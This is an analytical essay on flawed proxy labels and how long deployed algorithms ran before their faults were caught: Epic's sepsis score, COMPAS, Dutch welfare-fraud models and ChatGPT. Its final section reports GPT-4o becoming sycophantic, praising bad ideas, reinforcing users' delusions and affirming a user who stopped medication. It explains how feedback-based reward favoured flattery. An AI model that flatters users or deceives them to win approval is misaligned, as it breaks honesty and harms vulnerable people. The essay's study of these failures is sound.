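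Tuning the alert threshold could not have raised the AUROC from 0.63 to 0.76, because AUROC covers every possible threshold. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but misses more patients, and lowering it does the opposite. Michigan's threshold of six was also within Epic's recommended range. But tuning can also include deciding who gets the alert and what they do about it, which may matter a good deal for patients.

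Epic's complaint has some basis, because the score's performance did vary between hospitals. University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that, in a comparison of nine hospitals, the score did worse at those with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions. Michigan may therefore have been an unusually hard test. But Epic was selling the score to hospitals of every kind, and those with the sickest patients had the most to gain from a good warning.

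### Dating the fault

Sources disagree about when the score went into use. The *Fall of an Algorithm Case Database*, which Johnson and colleagues compiled for their study of campaigns against algorithms, gives 2015 in its date column and 2017 in its summary. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) gives 2018. Epic told Becker's that it developed the first model before the international definition known as Sepsis-3, published in February 2016, existed. Epic was therefore probably building the model in 2015, with hospitals starting to use it in 2017 or 2018. Michigan's records include scores from October 2018, so use began no later than that.

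| Start of deployment | Months to June 2021 |
|---|---|
| 2015 | 66–77 |
| 2017 | 42–53 |
| 2018, by October | 32–41 |

The best estimate of the detection lag is 42 to 53 months, and the disclosure lag is zero. The detection estimate treats the 2021 paper as the diagnosis because the researchers measured the score against clinical criteria and traced part of its shortfall to the billing label.

The score's reliance on doctors' orders became public a little later, when Ross, the STAT reporter, linked its failures to its use of antibiotic orders in an article on 27 September 2021. Kamran and colleagues published the first measurement of the effect in February 2024, 74 to 85 months after a 2017 launch. By then Epic had changed its model.

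Epic released the new version to customers in August 2022, 14 months after the Michigan paper appeared. Dutta and colleagues date the release to November, which would make the lag 17 months. Epic says it began work in February 2021, four months before the paper. If so, the paper did not prompt the repair, and someone at Epic may have known of the problem before anyone outside could document it. Epic gave the February date only after the criticism, and said simply that it wanted to improve the software.

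The new version only partly corrects the problem, because hospitals have to adopt it. In May 2025, 125 health care organizations were using the original score and 78 the new one, according to figures Epic gave Dutta and colleagues. By August, four years after the diagnosis, 95 had the new version and more than 100 still had the original, which had failed at Michigan.

### The second version

Epic changed the label to Sepsis-3, reduced the model's reliance on antibiotic orders, and replaced the weighted sum with a large set of small decision trees. STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms*, which drew on internal documents, reported that Epic also began recommending that each hospital train the model on its own patients before using it.

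Wong and colleagues tested both versions on the same 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems, including Michigan. The new version was clearly better at every site, with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. When the researchers counted only scores from before doctors showed signs of suspecting sepsis, the new version still reached 0.80 to 0.90.

Dutta and colleagues ran the new version silently at nine Mass General Brigham hospitals in 2024, so that its alerts couldn't influence doctors. Its AUROC was 0.89 across 198,494 encounters. They report no significant drop when they counted only scores from before clinicians recognized sepsis. But the AUROC fell to 0.75 when they removed scores that came after the first lactate order, so the new model may still rely partly on doctors' suspicions.

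False alarms remain common. At the threshold that best balanced missed cases against false alarms, the score at Mass General Brigham caught 82% of cases, with a median lead of 3.4 hours, and flagged about nine patients for each one with sepsis. At the four systems in the other study, staff would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case developing within 12 hours. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (June 2026) reported an AUROC of 0.86 using each patient's highest score and 0.62 judging every prediction separately. A nurse sees the current score and cannot know whether it will be the patient's highest.

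Local training also has to be repeated. Dutta and colleagues found no decline, but their study lasted only six months. Mayo Clinic Platform's *Lessons learned from misaligned algorithms* (2022) describes a different sepsis model whose AUROC fell from 0.73 to below 0.60 over several years, after a hospital changed its diagnosis codes and acquired other hospitals.

The new label is still a proxy. When researchers apply Sepsis-3 to patient records, they count an infection as suspected only if a doctor ordered both a culture and antibiotics. This excludes patients whose sepsis nobody treated, who would have gained the most from a warning. The label may also mark sepsis too late. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read descriptions of eight real cases and recommended starting antibiotics an average of seven hours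 before the patient met the Sepsis-3 definition. Some alerts that count as early may therefore come after a good doctor would have acted, although studies time the onset differently, so the seven hours can't be compared directly with the 3.4-hour lead at Mass General Brigham.

### Whether patients benefited

Epic responded to the 2024 study by saying that several organizations had used the same model with different workflows and published evidence of better patient outcomes. That evidence is weak. Dutta and colleagues cite a before-and-after study in which the odds of dying of sepsis in hospital fell by 44% once alerts began. But the researchers identified sepsis by billing codes, and a hospital that has become more alert to sepsis will also record milder cases, which lowers the death rate even if no one's care improves.

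A randomized trial provides better evidence. It took place in the emergency department of MetroHealth, a Cleveland hospital system that used Epic's original score. Staff treated some patients as usual, and for others the system alerted both physicians and pharmacists. The second group got antibiotics significantly faster and spent more days alive and out of hospital. Yasir Tarabichi, one of the researchers, argued that other studies had judged the score in isolation, which isn't how hospitals use it. Another hospital study, cited by Kamran and colleagues, found no improvement in the time to antibiotics. Alerting pharmacists may explain the difference, since they can start preparing the drug sooner even when the doctor already suspects sepsis.

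Neither of the large 2026 studies measured whether the new version saves lives.

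## Risk scores trained on arrests and on past fraud investigations

Optum's cost score and Epic's first sepsis score used bills to measure illness. Courts and welfare offices have a similar problem because they want to know who will break the law or cheat, but their files record only the people officials caught. COMPAS, a score that US courts, jails and probation departments use, predicts whether police will arrest someone again. The Dutch city of Rotterdam chose welfare recipients for fraud checks with a model trained on the city's own earlier checks.

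The COMPAS risk score became the best-known example of a biased algorithm in 2016. Its critics and defenders disagreed about how to count its errors, but both used arrests to decide whether a prediction was wrong.

### What COMPAS predicts

COMPAS stands for Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions. Tim Brennan, a statistics professor, and Dave Wells, a corrections official, founded its developer, Northpointe, in 1989. Northpointe's *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* (2012) dates the first version to 1998.

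Staff collect answers to 137 questions from interviews and criminal records. The software weights the relevant answers, adds them up and ranks the total against the totals of a reference group of offenders to give a score from 1 to 10. Scores of 1 to 4 count as low risk, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high. Northpointe has published which items go into the scores but keeps the weights secret.

Arrests are also inputs to the calculation. The violence score is higher for people who are younger or were first arrested younger. It also goes up with past violence, problems with work or school, and past failures to comply with supervision. The manual describes a 51-year-old man, first arrested at 33, who has several arrests for assault and other offences and scores 3. If he were 25 and had first been arrested at 16, he would score 8. How early someone is first arrested depends partly on what he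 does and partly on how closely police watch his neighbourhood.

According to the manual, Northpointe developed the general score "to predict new offenses" within two years. But most of the studies the manual cites as evidence counted arrests, and two from Michigan counted convictions. Northpointe's own 2009 study defined recidivism, or relapse into crime, as "a finger-printable arrest involving a charge and a filing". The true objective is therefore to predict new offenses, and rearrest is the proxy. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026), a law paper, explains that developers use rearrest because no data on reoffending exist. It quotes the researchers Abigail Jacobs and Hanna Wallach, who object that COMPAS "fails to account for false arrests or crimes that do not result in arrests".

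Most thefts and burglaries never lead to an arrest, so they are missing from the labels used to train these risk scores. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) cites FBI figures showing that police solved 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes.

### Broward County starts using the score

The sheriff's office in Broward County, Florida, began using COMPAS in May 2008. Its jails were crowded, and it wanted to identify defendants it could safely release before trial, according to *Machine Bias* (2016), an investigation by the non-profit newsroom ProPublica. Staff also used the scores to decide how closely to supervise people. John Hurley, the judge at most of the release hearings, began receiving the scores in March 2009.

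Blomberg, Bales and colleagues evaluated the score for the sheriff more than two years after the start, in *Validation of the COMPAS Risk Assessment Classification Instrument* (2010). They found no earlier research that had tested whether COMPAS could predict rearrest or missed court dates before trial, the county's main use for it. They then tracked new arrests for up to 12 months among 5,575 people whom the jail had released in 2009. ProPublica reports that they judged the score's accuracy "equivalent" across races. Like the actuaries' tests of Impact Pro, this one checked the score only against its own proxy, in this case arrests.

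Other places also used the score for years before testing it. New York State began a pilot for people on probation in 2001 and published its first full evaluation in 2012. The evaluators found the score 71% accurate and did not compare results by race.

The scores could lengthen prison sentences. In 2013 a Wisconsin judge saw that Paul Zilly, who had stolen a lawnmower and some tools, had a high score for future violence. The judge rejected a plea deal for a year in county jail and sentenced Zilly to two years in state prison. Brennan testified on appeal that he hadn't designed the software for sentencing. The judge cut the term to 18 months and said he would probably have given that sentence if he had not seen the score.

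### ProPublica's count of the errors

ProPublica published its analysis in May 2016. It had used a public records request to obtain the scores of people assessed in Broward in 2013 and 2014, and had matched them to court records by name and date of birth. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* follows Northpointe's practice and mostly defines recidivism as a new arrest within two years. The main comparison covers 7,214 people and counts both medium and high scores as "higher risk".

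| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of people with no new arrest who had a medium or high score | 805 of 1,795 (44.9%) | 349 of 1,488 (23.5%) |
| Share of people with a new arrest who had a low score | 532 of 1,901 (28.0%) | 461 of 966 (47.7%) |
| Share of people with a medium or high score who had a new arrest | 1,369 of 2,174 (63.0%) | 505 of 854 (59.1%) |

ProPublica based its charge of bias on the first two rows. Among people who were not arrested again, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as White defendants to have a medium or high score. The violence score was also inaccurate, since only 20% of the people it marked as likely to commit violent crimes were later arrested for one.

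Northpointe rejected the analysis and relied on the third row, which shows that a medium or high score corresponded to roughly the same chance of rearrest for both races. This property is called predictive parity. *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, by Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, defended the score on the similar ground of calibration, which requires each individual score to correspond to the same chance of rearrest regardless of race.

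*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that ProPublica had mistakenly kept too many people with new arrests in its two-year sample, which made rearrest look more common than it was and raised the percentages in the third row. The mistake did not affect the first two rows, which are calculated separately for people with and without new arrests, so the story's best-known finding still holds.

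### Why the two sides could both be right

Chouldechova showed that the two measures of fairness conflict by simple arithmetic. Let $p$ be the share of a group whom police arrest again, and let $PPV$ be the share of flagged people whom they arrest again. $FNR$ is the share of rearrested people whom the score missed, and $FPR$ is the share of all the others whom it wrongly flagged. In a group of $N$ people, the score correctly flags $(1-FNR)\,pN$. For each correct flag there are $(1-PPV)/PPV$ wrong ones. Dividing the number of wrong flags by the $(1-p)N$ people with no new arrest gives

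$$FPR=\frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-PPV}{PPV}\cdot(1-FNR)$$

If a risk score has the same positive predictive value (the share of people labeled high-risk who reoffend) for two groups with different recidivism rates, it can't have both the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate for the two groups. In ProPublica's data, the recidivism rate was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for White defendants.

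In an invented example, a score is equally good at catching future arrestees in two groups of 1,000 people, and a flag means the same thing in both:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People with a new arrest | 500 | 300 |
| Of these, flagged | 300 (60%) | 180 (60%) |
| Wrongly flagged | 200 | 120 |
| Share of flags that were right | 60% | 60% |
| Share of people with no new arrest who were flagged | 200 of 500 (40%) | 120 of 700 (17%) |

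A law-abiding member of group A is more than twice as likely to be flagged, even though nothing in the score's design treats the groups differently.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved a more general version in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). They required calibration within each group, the same average score in both groups for people who have the outcome, and the same average score in both groups for people who don't. All three conditions can hold only if prediction is perfect or the groups have the same base rate, meaning the same share of people with the outcome. The result also covers approximate versions of the conditions and applies to judges who estimate risk without a computer.

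An owner can choose which condition to give up, but the choice has drawbacks. Chouldechova calculated what would happen if Broward lowered the rate of wrong flags among Black defendants to the White rate and kept the meaning of a flag the same for both groups. The score would then miss about 70% of the Black defendants with new arrests, compared with 28% in ProPublica's table. She thought it might be better, at least in some cases, to let a flag mean slightly different things in the two groups.

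ProPublica's figures and Northpointe's are therefore compatible. A defendant who would have stayed out of trouble has good reason to care about the first row of the table, while a judge who wants a score of 7 to mean the same for everyone cares about the third.

### What both sides left out

ProPublica and Northpointe both treated people with no new arrest as people who had not reoffended, so their tests cannot separate a difference in behaviour from a difference in policing. Suppose that in the invented example 600 people in each group commit a new crime, and police arrest 500 of them in group A and 300 in group B. The groups behave identically, but the score flags 500 people in group A and 300 in group B. Northpointe's test would show no problem, because the flags match the arrests equally well in both groups. ProPublica's test would show unequal errors, but it would show the same ones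 if 500 and 300 were the true numbers of offenders.

Chouldechova wrote at the end of her paper that many people recorded as law-abiding may have reoffended, and that fairness tests based on arrests may mislead if police catch one group more often than another. Later research mostly accepted arrests as the measure of reoffending. Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021) complain in *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* that many proposed methods for reducing bias simply equalize errors in predicting rearrest.

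The score may also help cause the arrests it predicts. Broward's pretrial staff recommended electronic monitoring for people with combined scores of 8 to 10, while people with scores of 5 or less reported in person every other month. Officials presumably notice more of what the higher-scoring group does.

Arrest data may not always err in the direction that critics of COMPAS often assume. Fogliato and colleagues cite ample evidence that racial minorities face a higher risk of arrest for drug and traffic offences. They also examined about 3.5 million violent incidents, each with one victim and one offender, that police in 16 states reported to the FBI between 2007 and 2016. Within a state, police arrested Black and White offenders at similar rates for murder and rape. For robbery and assault they generally arrested White offenders more often, largely because police agencies that dealt with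 a higher share of Black offenders made fewer arrests. The researchers suggest that police may put less effort into the less serious crimes against Black victims, or that Black communities with a history of over-policing may be less willing to cooperate.

If this pattern holds elsewhere, a score trained on arrests for violence could understate the risk from some Black offenders relative to White ones, while a score trained on all arrests, including drug arrests, could overstate it. However, Florida is not among the 16 states, the data omit unreported crimes, and the estimated effect of race changed sign depending on which crimes the researchers analyzed. The study is still good evidence that arrest is an uneven measure of crime, because arrest rates varied widely by place and type of offence.

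*The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System* (2023) tries to correct for the unevenness. It starts with people in Harris County, Texas, who have an arrest record, and estimates how many crimes lie behind the arrests:

$$\text{estimated offences}=\frac{\text{arrests}}{\text{arrest rate}}$$

A hundred arrests imply 200 offences if police make an arrest for half of all offences, and 500 if they make one for a fifth. The arrest rates come from national surveys of crime victims and drug use, so the estimated number of offences depends on what people tell the surveyors. Studies of bias in these scores commonly compare people with matching arrest records, but the paper argues that those people may have committed quite different amounts of crime.

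### When someone detected the arrest problem

Criminologists knew about the weakness of arrest data well before 2016. A 2013 Canadian study of a rival score, the Level of Service Inventory, found that minorities scored higher and suggested that "systematic bias within the justice system may distort the measurement of 'true' recidivism". ProPublica quotes the study, but under the rule for known weaknesses it does not count as a diagnosis of COMPAS.

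The unequal errors were also easy to look for. In 2006, two years before Broward began using COMPAS, Kevin Whiteacre of the Salvation Army tested a version of the same rival score on a sample of 532 men. He found that it had wrongly rated 42.7% of African Americans as high risk, against 27.7% of White men. He urged institutions to check their own scores with a simple table, the method ProPublica later used. A 2008 study reported that COMPAS also worked unevenly across ethnic groups. Northpointe fairly objected that the study had follow-up data on only 276 people, and that only one of the White people among them had reoffended.

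| Date | Event | Months since May 2008 | How it counts for the arrest proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2010 | Florida State tests the score against rearrest | 28 | No detection |
| May 2016 | ProPublica reports unequal errors | 96 | Warning |
| February 2017 | Chouldechova points out that the data miss unsolved crimes | 105 | Warning |
| May 2021 | Fogliato and colleagues measure arrest rates by race in other states | 156 | Evidence about the proxy, but not from COMPAS |

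ProPublica found that COMPAS made different kinds of errors for Black and White defendants, and the detection lag for that fault is 96 months. Its evidence doesn't show that the score tracks arrests better than crimes. No published study seems to have measured that difference for Broward's scores, so the detection lag for using arrests as a proxy for crimes has no end date. That lag is at least 156 months, even if the 2021 study comes close enough to count. Counting from Broward's start also favors Northpointe, because New York's pilot began seven years earlier, in 2001. From that year, the lag to ProPublica's story is 173 to 184 months.

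Academics noticed the problem, and journalists made the public care about a related one. The county's response was mild. David Scharf, who ran community programmes for the sheriff, said his office would look at the findings closely. Hurley said he hadn't relied on COMPAS "in a couple years".

There is no documented correction of the label. In the health-care case, the researchers could replace cost with illness because the hospital had records of both. Courts have no record of the crimes that police never connected to anyone, so this blindness is close to what Bajaj calls structural. The usual partial remedy is to predict only arrests for violence, where police have less discretion, but the 16-state study shows that this label is uneven too. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) still uses rearrest as a stand-in when it tests COMPAS, but calls that choice debatable.

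COMPAS is still in use. *Validation of the COMPAS at the Bernalillo County Metropolitan Detention Center* (Severson, 2026) describes a New Mexico jail that uses it to assign inmates to security levels.

### Rotterdam's fraud model

In 2017 Rotterdam began using a machine-learning model to help decide which welfare recipients to investigate for fraud. *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms* (Feathers, 2023) reports that the consulting firm Accenture built it. Every year the model turned hundreds of details about each person into a single risk score. Lighthouse Reports' *Inside a Fraud Prediction Algorithm* mentions addresses, hobbies and mental health history among these details. The model had learned from 12,707 earlier investigations and scored roughly 30,000 recipients, according to a WIRED story reprinted by PS News (2023). Officials considered the scores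 when choosing whom to investigate, so Feathers overstates the model's role in writing that the city used it to deny benefits to tens of thousands of people.

The goal was to find people who were cheating, and the proxy was the outcome of past investigations. These records don't cover people the city never investigated, and they can be misleading even about those it did. In an invented example, 10% of single parents and 10% of couples break the rules. The city investigates 100 single parents after tip-offs from neighbours and finds 40 violations. It also investigates 100 couples chosen at random and finds 10. A model trained on these files would rate single parents as four times as risky, and testing it on held-back files from the same investigations would seem to confirm this.

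In 2021 the city paused the model after a critical audit. The auditors found that people could not tell whether the algorithm had flagged them, and that some of the data risked producing biased results, according to WIRED's story as republished by the Rainforest Journalism Fund. The first finding helps explain why the people affected had not identified the problem in four years of use. One of them, a Moroccan-born mother of two named Imane, knew that the city had investigated her repeatedly, but only the model's files showed that it had ranked her as high risk.

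Lighthouse Reports, a non-profit newsroom, and WIRED had asked for those files under freedom-of-information law. Feathers reports that Rotterdam handed over the model and details of how it worked, and that officials sent some of the key information by accident. This gave the reporters both the algorithm and its training data, which outsiders almost never get. They reconstructed the system, tested it, and published the results on 6 March 2023. According to WIRED's main story, the model discriminated by ethnicity and gender and had basic flaws that made it "both inaccurate and unfair". Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher, told the reporters that it amounted to "random guessing" (Lighthouse Reports, 2023).

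The reporters tested the actual model, so their results are strong evidence that its scores were a poor guide to fraud. It's less clear how much of the fault came from the labels, because the model also used inputs such as people's hobbies, which could have caused errors.

The sources give only years for the start and the pause:

| Period | Months |
|---|---|
| Start (2017) to audit and pause (2021) | 37–59 |
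| Start (2017) to published tests (March 2023) | 63–74 |
| Pause (2021) to published tests (March 2023) | 15–26 |

The audit is best classed as a warning, because it described a risk of bias but did not measure any. That dates the diagnosis to March 2023, with a detection lag of 63 to 74 months and a disclosure lag of zero. The correction came 15 to 26 months before the diagnosis, when Rotterdam stopped the model because of the warning. If the city had waited until someone measured the bias, the model would have kept scoring recipients for at least another year.

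### Amsterdam's pilot

Amsterdam tried to build a fairer model, Smart Check, but abandoned it before full deployment, according to a June 2025 account by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. Smart Check screened new welfare applications and flagged those that seemed to need investigation. It used 15 characteristics and left out gender and nationality. But its labels came from about 3,400 past investigations, the same kind of source as Rotterdam's.

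The city tested the model on past data before using it and found that it wrongly flagged people without Dutch nationality more often than Dutch nationals. Engineers reweighted the training records, the difference shrank, and the model appeared ready to use.

In 2023 Amsterdam tested the model on real applications for three months and compared its results with caseworkers' judgments. The model flagged more applicants than the caseworkers did but was no better at finding those who needed investigation. Its bias had also shifted, and it now wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often. The city ended the project that November.

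The pilot exposed applicants to a faulty model for three months, compared with three to five years in Rotterdam. It also revealed a fault that tests on past data had missed, which suggests the repair worked better on the old files than on the people who applied in 2023. The comparison with caseworkers gave the city a reason to stop even if the bias could have been fixed.

But the pilot still relied on Amsterdam's investigators to decide which flags were wrong, so it could show that the model did no better than existing staff but could not reveal a kind of cheating that they usually overlook.

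## Flattery in ChatGPT: the update withdrawn in days and the version that stayed for months

In April 2025 OpenAI tried a new version of ChatGPT on a small number of people before releasing it to everyone. The trial went well, apparently because people enjoyed being flattered, whereas Amsterdam had dropped its fraud model after a trial on real applicants went badly. OpenAI withdrew the new version within days of the full release, but the earlier version it restored was also too flattering and stayed the default for more than three months.

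AI researchers call this behaviour sycophancy. A Stanford paper, quoted by Goldman (2025) in *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up*, describes models that "sacrifice truthfulness for user agreement". OpenAI had already ruled this out and recorded its true objective in its Model Spec, the company's written rules for model behaviour, which state that "The assistant exists to help the user, not flatter them" (quoted in Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, 2025).

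### What the thumbs-up data did to the reward

OpenAI launched GPT-4o in ChatGPT in May 2024 and released five major updates to its personality and helpfulness over the next year. For each update, engineers train the model on good sample answers and then adjust it with reward signals. They test many small changes separately, combine them into one model and evaluate the result.

For the April update, OpenAI added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's answers. This was sensible to try because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer the more agreeable answer. OpenAI's early assessment was that the update's changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

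OpenAI did not give the weights or explain what the primary signal measures, but an invented example shows how this can happen. A user asks for an opinion on a weak business plan, and the model can give a frank answer or a flattering one. Let $P$ be the primary signal's score for an answer, $T$ the score from the thumbs data, and $w$ the weight on the thumbs data. The reward is

$$R=(1-w)\,P+w\,T$$

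| | Frank answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| Primary signal, $P$ | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Thumbs data, $T$ | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Reward if $w=0$ | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Reward if $w=0.2$ | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| Reward if $w=0.4$ | 0.64 | 0.66 |

The flattering answer gets the higher combined score once $w$ passes 0.375, although the frank one still scores higher on the primary signal by as much as before. Training then makes flattering answers more likely, for this question and for others like it.

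The example also suggests why testing each change separately didn't help. Suppose two changes each raise $w$ by 0.2. Either one alone leaves the frank answer ahead, but together they put the flattering answer ahead. OpenAI says something similar happened with its changes to user feedback, memory and the freshness of the training data, each of which "had looked beneficial individually". In some cases the memory feature, which lets ChatGPT draw on earlier conversations, made the flattery worse, though OpenAI had no evidence that it did so in general.

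### Four days in April

The fullest account of the release is Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Engineers made many versions of the update and kept the handful with the best scores for intelligence and safety. In A/B tests, users preferred the answers of a version known internally as HH and were more likely to come back to it daily, according to four employees.

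The return rate mattered a good deal by then. In early 2023, Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, had brought in a company to measure usage, a decision he said was "controversial at the time". OpenAI's spokeswoman defended the measure, saying people come back to a product because it is useful. That is often true, but people also come back to a chatbot that flatters them.

OpenAI also has staff try out each model by hand, a step it calls a "vibe check". A member of the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone told the Times that the team thought HH felt off. HH was too eager to keep conversations going and praised users in over-the-top language, and three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. In OpenAI's milder account, some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off and some were more concerned about tone and style, but nobody explicitly flagged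 sycophancy during hands-on testing. If the employees are right, the company had a specific warning before launch. OpenAI agrees that it overrode its testers because of the good test results, and has said this was "the wrong call".

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 24–25 April | OpenAI releases HH to all users, who start complaining almost at once |
| 27 April | OpenAI changes the system prompt late on Sunday night |
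| 28–29 April | OpenAI restores an earlier version, which takes about 24 hours |
| 29–30 April | OpenAI's first public account blames too much focus on short-term feedback |
| 2 May | OpenAI's second account names the thumbs data |

The flattery was easy to spot. One user asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". Some replies were dangerous. Georgetown Law cites a case in which a user claimed to have stopped taking medication and to be hearing radio signals through the walls, and ChatGPT replied, "I'm proud of you".

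The system prompt, hidden instructions that ChatGPT receives with every conversation, may have caused some of the flattery. A hacker known as Pliny the Liberator published what he said were the old and new prompts. The old one instructed the model to match the user's "vibe", and the new one instructed it to avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at OpenAI, wrote on X that the update had launched with a system message that had unintended effects.

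OpenAI changed the prompt first but still replaced the model, which suggests that the prompt wasn't the main cause. On Monday 28 April it began examining what had gone into HH, and concluded that it had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. OpenAI had the training recipe and could compare versions, so its conclusion is probably right, although it has not published the comparison.

In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI promised to weight "long-term user satisfaction" heavily. That would not necessarily have stopped the withdrawn update, HH, which did well on whether users came back daily as well as on their immediate preferences.

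### The version that came back

Hill and Valentino-DeVries report in the Times that OpenAI went back to a version called GG, which it had released in late March. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, from DeepLearning.AI, names a version from November 2024 instead. The Times account is more convincing because it explains that OpenAI chose GG to keep the March update's gains in maths, science and coding. OpenAI said only that it had restored an earlier version with "more balanced" behaviour.

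GG was more balanced than HH but still sycophantic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on X that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic and annoying. As Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out, those updates included GG, which OpenAI had just restored.

OpenAI had received another sign in March, when Altman and other leaders got many puzzling emails from people who were having extraordinary conversations with ChatGPT. These people believed that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe. Altman passed the emails to a few deputies. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, said the emails "got it on our radar".

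These emails were a warning, but they don't show why ChatGPT was behaving this way. GG arrived only in late March, so some of the people who wrote them were probably using an earlier version. The Times describes a series of updates in early 2025 that raised usage and made ChatGPT more like a friend. The drift towards flattery may therefore have begun weeks or months before GG.

### Counting the harm

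The Times found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. An accountant in New York came to believe he was living in a simulated reality. Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter in Toronto, believed he had found a formula that would break the internet.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, later went through Brooks's logs and found that ChatGPT had agreed with Brooks in 86% of its messages and flattered him in 91%, according to the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) against OpenAI. When Brooks asked whether the theory was real or just role-playing, ChatGPT assured him it was real.

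Such logs are good evidence that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, but they can't show whether a user would have become ill anyway. Some professionals told the Times that 5% to 15% of people may be prone to delusional thinking, so among hundreds of millions of users, some would have had a crisis whichever version they used. Reporters also can't collect a representative sample, and the published count doesn't separate cases involving GG from those involving the versions before and after it.

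After GPT-5 came out in August 2025, OpenAI estimated from a statistical sample of conversations that 0.07% of users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15%, or about 1.2 million, showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. There is no comparable figure from the spring, so nobody outside OpenAI can say how much of this the flattery caused.

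An earlier study might have made OpenAI more suspicious of its return rate. In autumn 2024 its safety researchers and a team from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) analysed survey answers from more than 4,000 ChatGPT users, and followed 981 people who had agreed to use it daily for a month. On average, the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes. This is only a correlation, and lonely people may talk to a chatbot more. Still, OpenAI had reason to think that many of its most frequent users were not doing well. A few months later it chose HH partly because people came back to it more often.

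### Why OpenAI caught the jump and missed the drift

People who complained about HH had been using GG the day before, so they could notice the difference without measuring anything. The change was sudden and affected everyone at once, and some of the most vocal users posted screenshots within hours.

When a model changes slowly, users have no clear before and after to compare, and A/B tests may not provide one either. Suppose ChatGPT endorses 20% of bad ideas, and each of five updates raises this by five percentage points. If every test compares the new version with the current one, users compare 25% with 20%, then 30% with 25%, and like the newer version slightly better each time. The rate reaches 45% after five updates, but no test has compared that version with the original. OpenAI has not published the results for its five updates, so it is a guess whether GPT-4o drifted this way, though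 Altman's reference to "the last couple of" updates fits.

A direct test would have caught either kind of change, but OpenAI's pre-release checks did not include one for sycophancy. Its research on related problems, such as emotional reliance, had not yet become part of the deployment process. The tests it used to block a release mostly concerned malicious users. Its rival Anthropic had built a sycophancy evaluation in 2022, so this is another case of what Bajaj calls incidental blindness.

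OpenAI's investigators searched conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but they were not yet looking for self-harm or psychological distress. The company could hardly rely on complaints to find users in trouble, because the people who wrote to Altman in March were not complaining, and someone who believes that ChatGPT has recognized their genius is unlikely to press the thumbs-down button.

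Long conversations made this worse, because a thumbs-up rates one answer and Brooks's delusion grew over weeks of answers. In August 2025, after the parents of a teenager who had died by suicide sued the company, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations.

Some staff had worried about this kind of harm for years. In 2020 Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, studied Replika, an app that used OpenAI's technology to let people create chatbot friends. She found that the underlying model sometimes gave disturbing advice to vulnerable people. She told the Times that training chatbots to keep people coming back was risky and that some of the harm "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". Under the rule for known weaknesses, her finding doesn't count as a diagnosis of ChatGPT, but it makes the missing test harder to excuse.

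### GPT-5 and the slow removal of GPT-4o

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o as the default model with GPT-5, which was less validating and pushed back against delusional thinking. In October, Common Sense Media, a child advocacy group, and psychiatrists at Stanford compared the two models. Nina Vasan, who directs the Stanford lab, said GPT-5 was better at detecting mental health problems and gave more specific advice, but could not pick up harmful patterns over a long conversation. The MIT lab that had worked with OpenAI also found that GPT-5 did significantly better in simulated crises, but still faltered when users described feeling addicted to chatbots.

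These tests are better evidence than OpenAI's description of GPT-5 because outsiders ran them, but they measured how the models handled distress and did not measure flattery in general.

Many users disliked the change, saying GPT-5 was colder, and some felt they had lost a friend. OpenAI had meant to withdraw GPT-4o, but it brought the model back for paying subscribers after protests, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). Users had complained about flattery in April, but those who complained in August wanted the flattering model back, which is a problem for any company that hopes users will report flattery.

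By mid-October Altman said that OpenAI had managed to "mitigate the serious mental health issues", and customers could choose a friendlier personality for the chatbot. The same month, Turley declared a "Code Orange" because of pressure from competitors. He wrote that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

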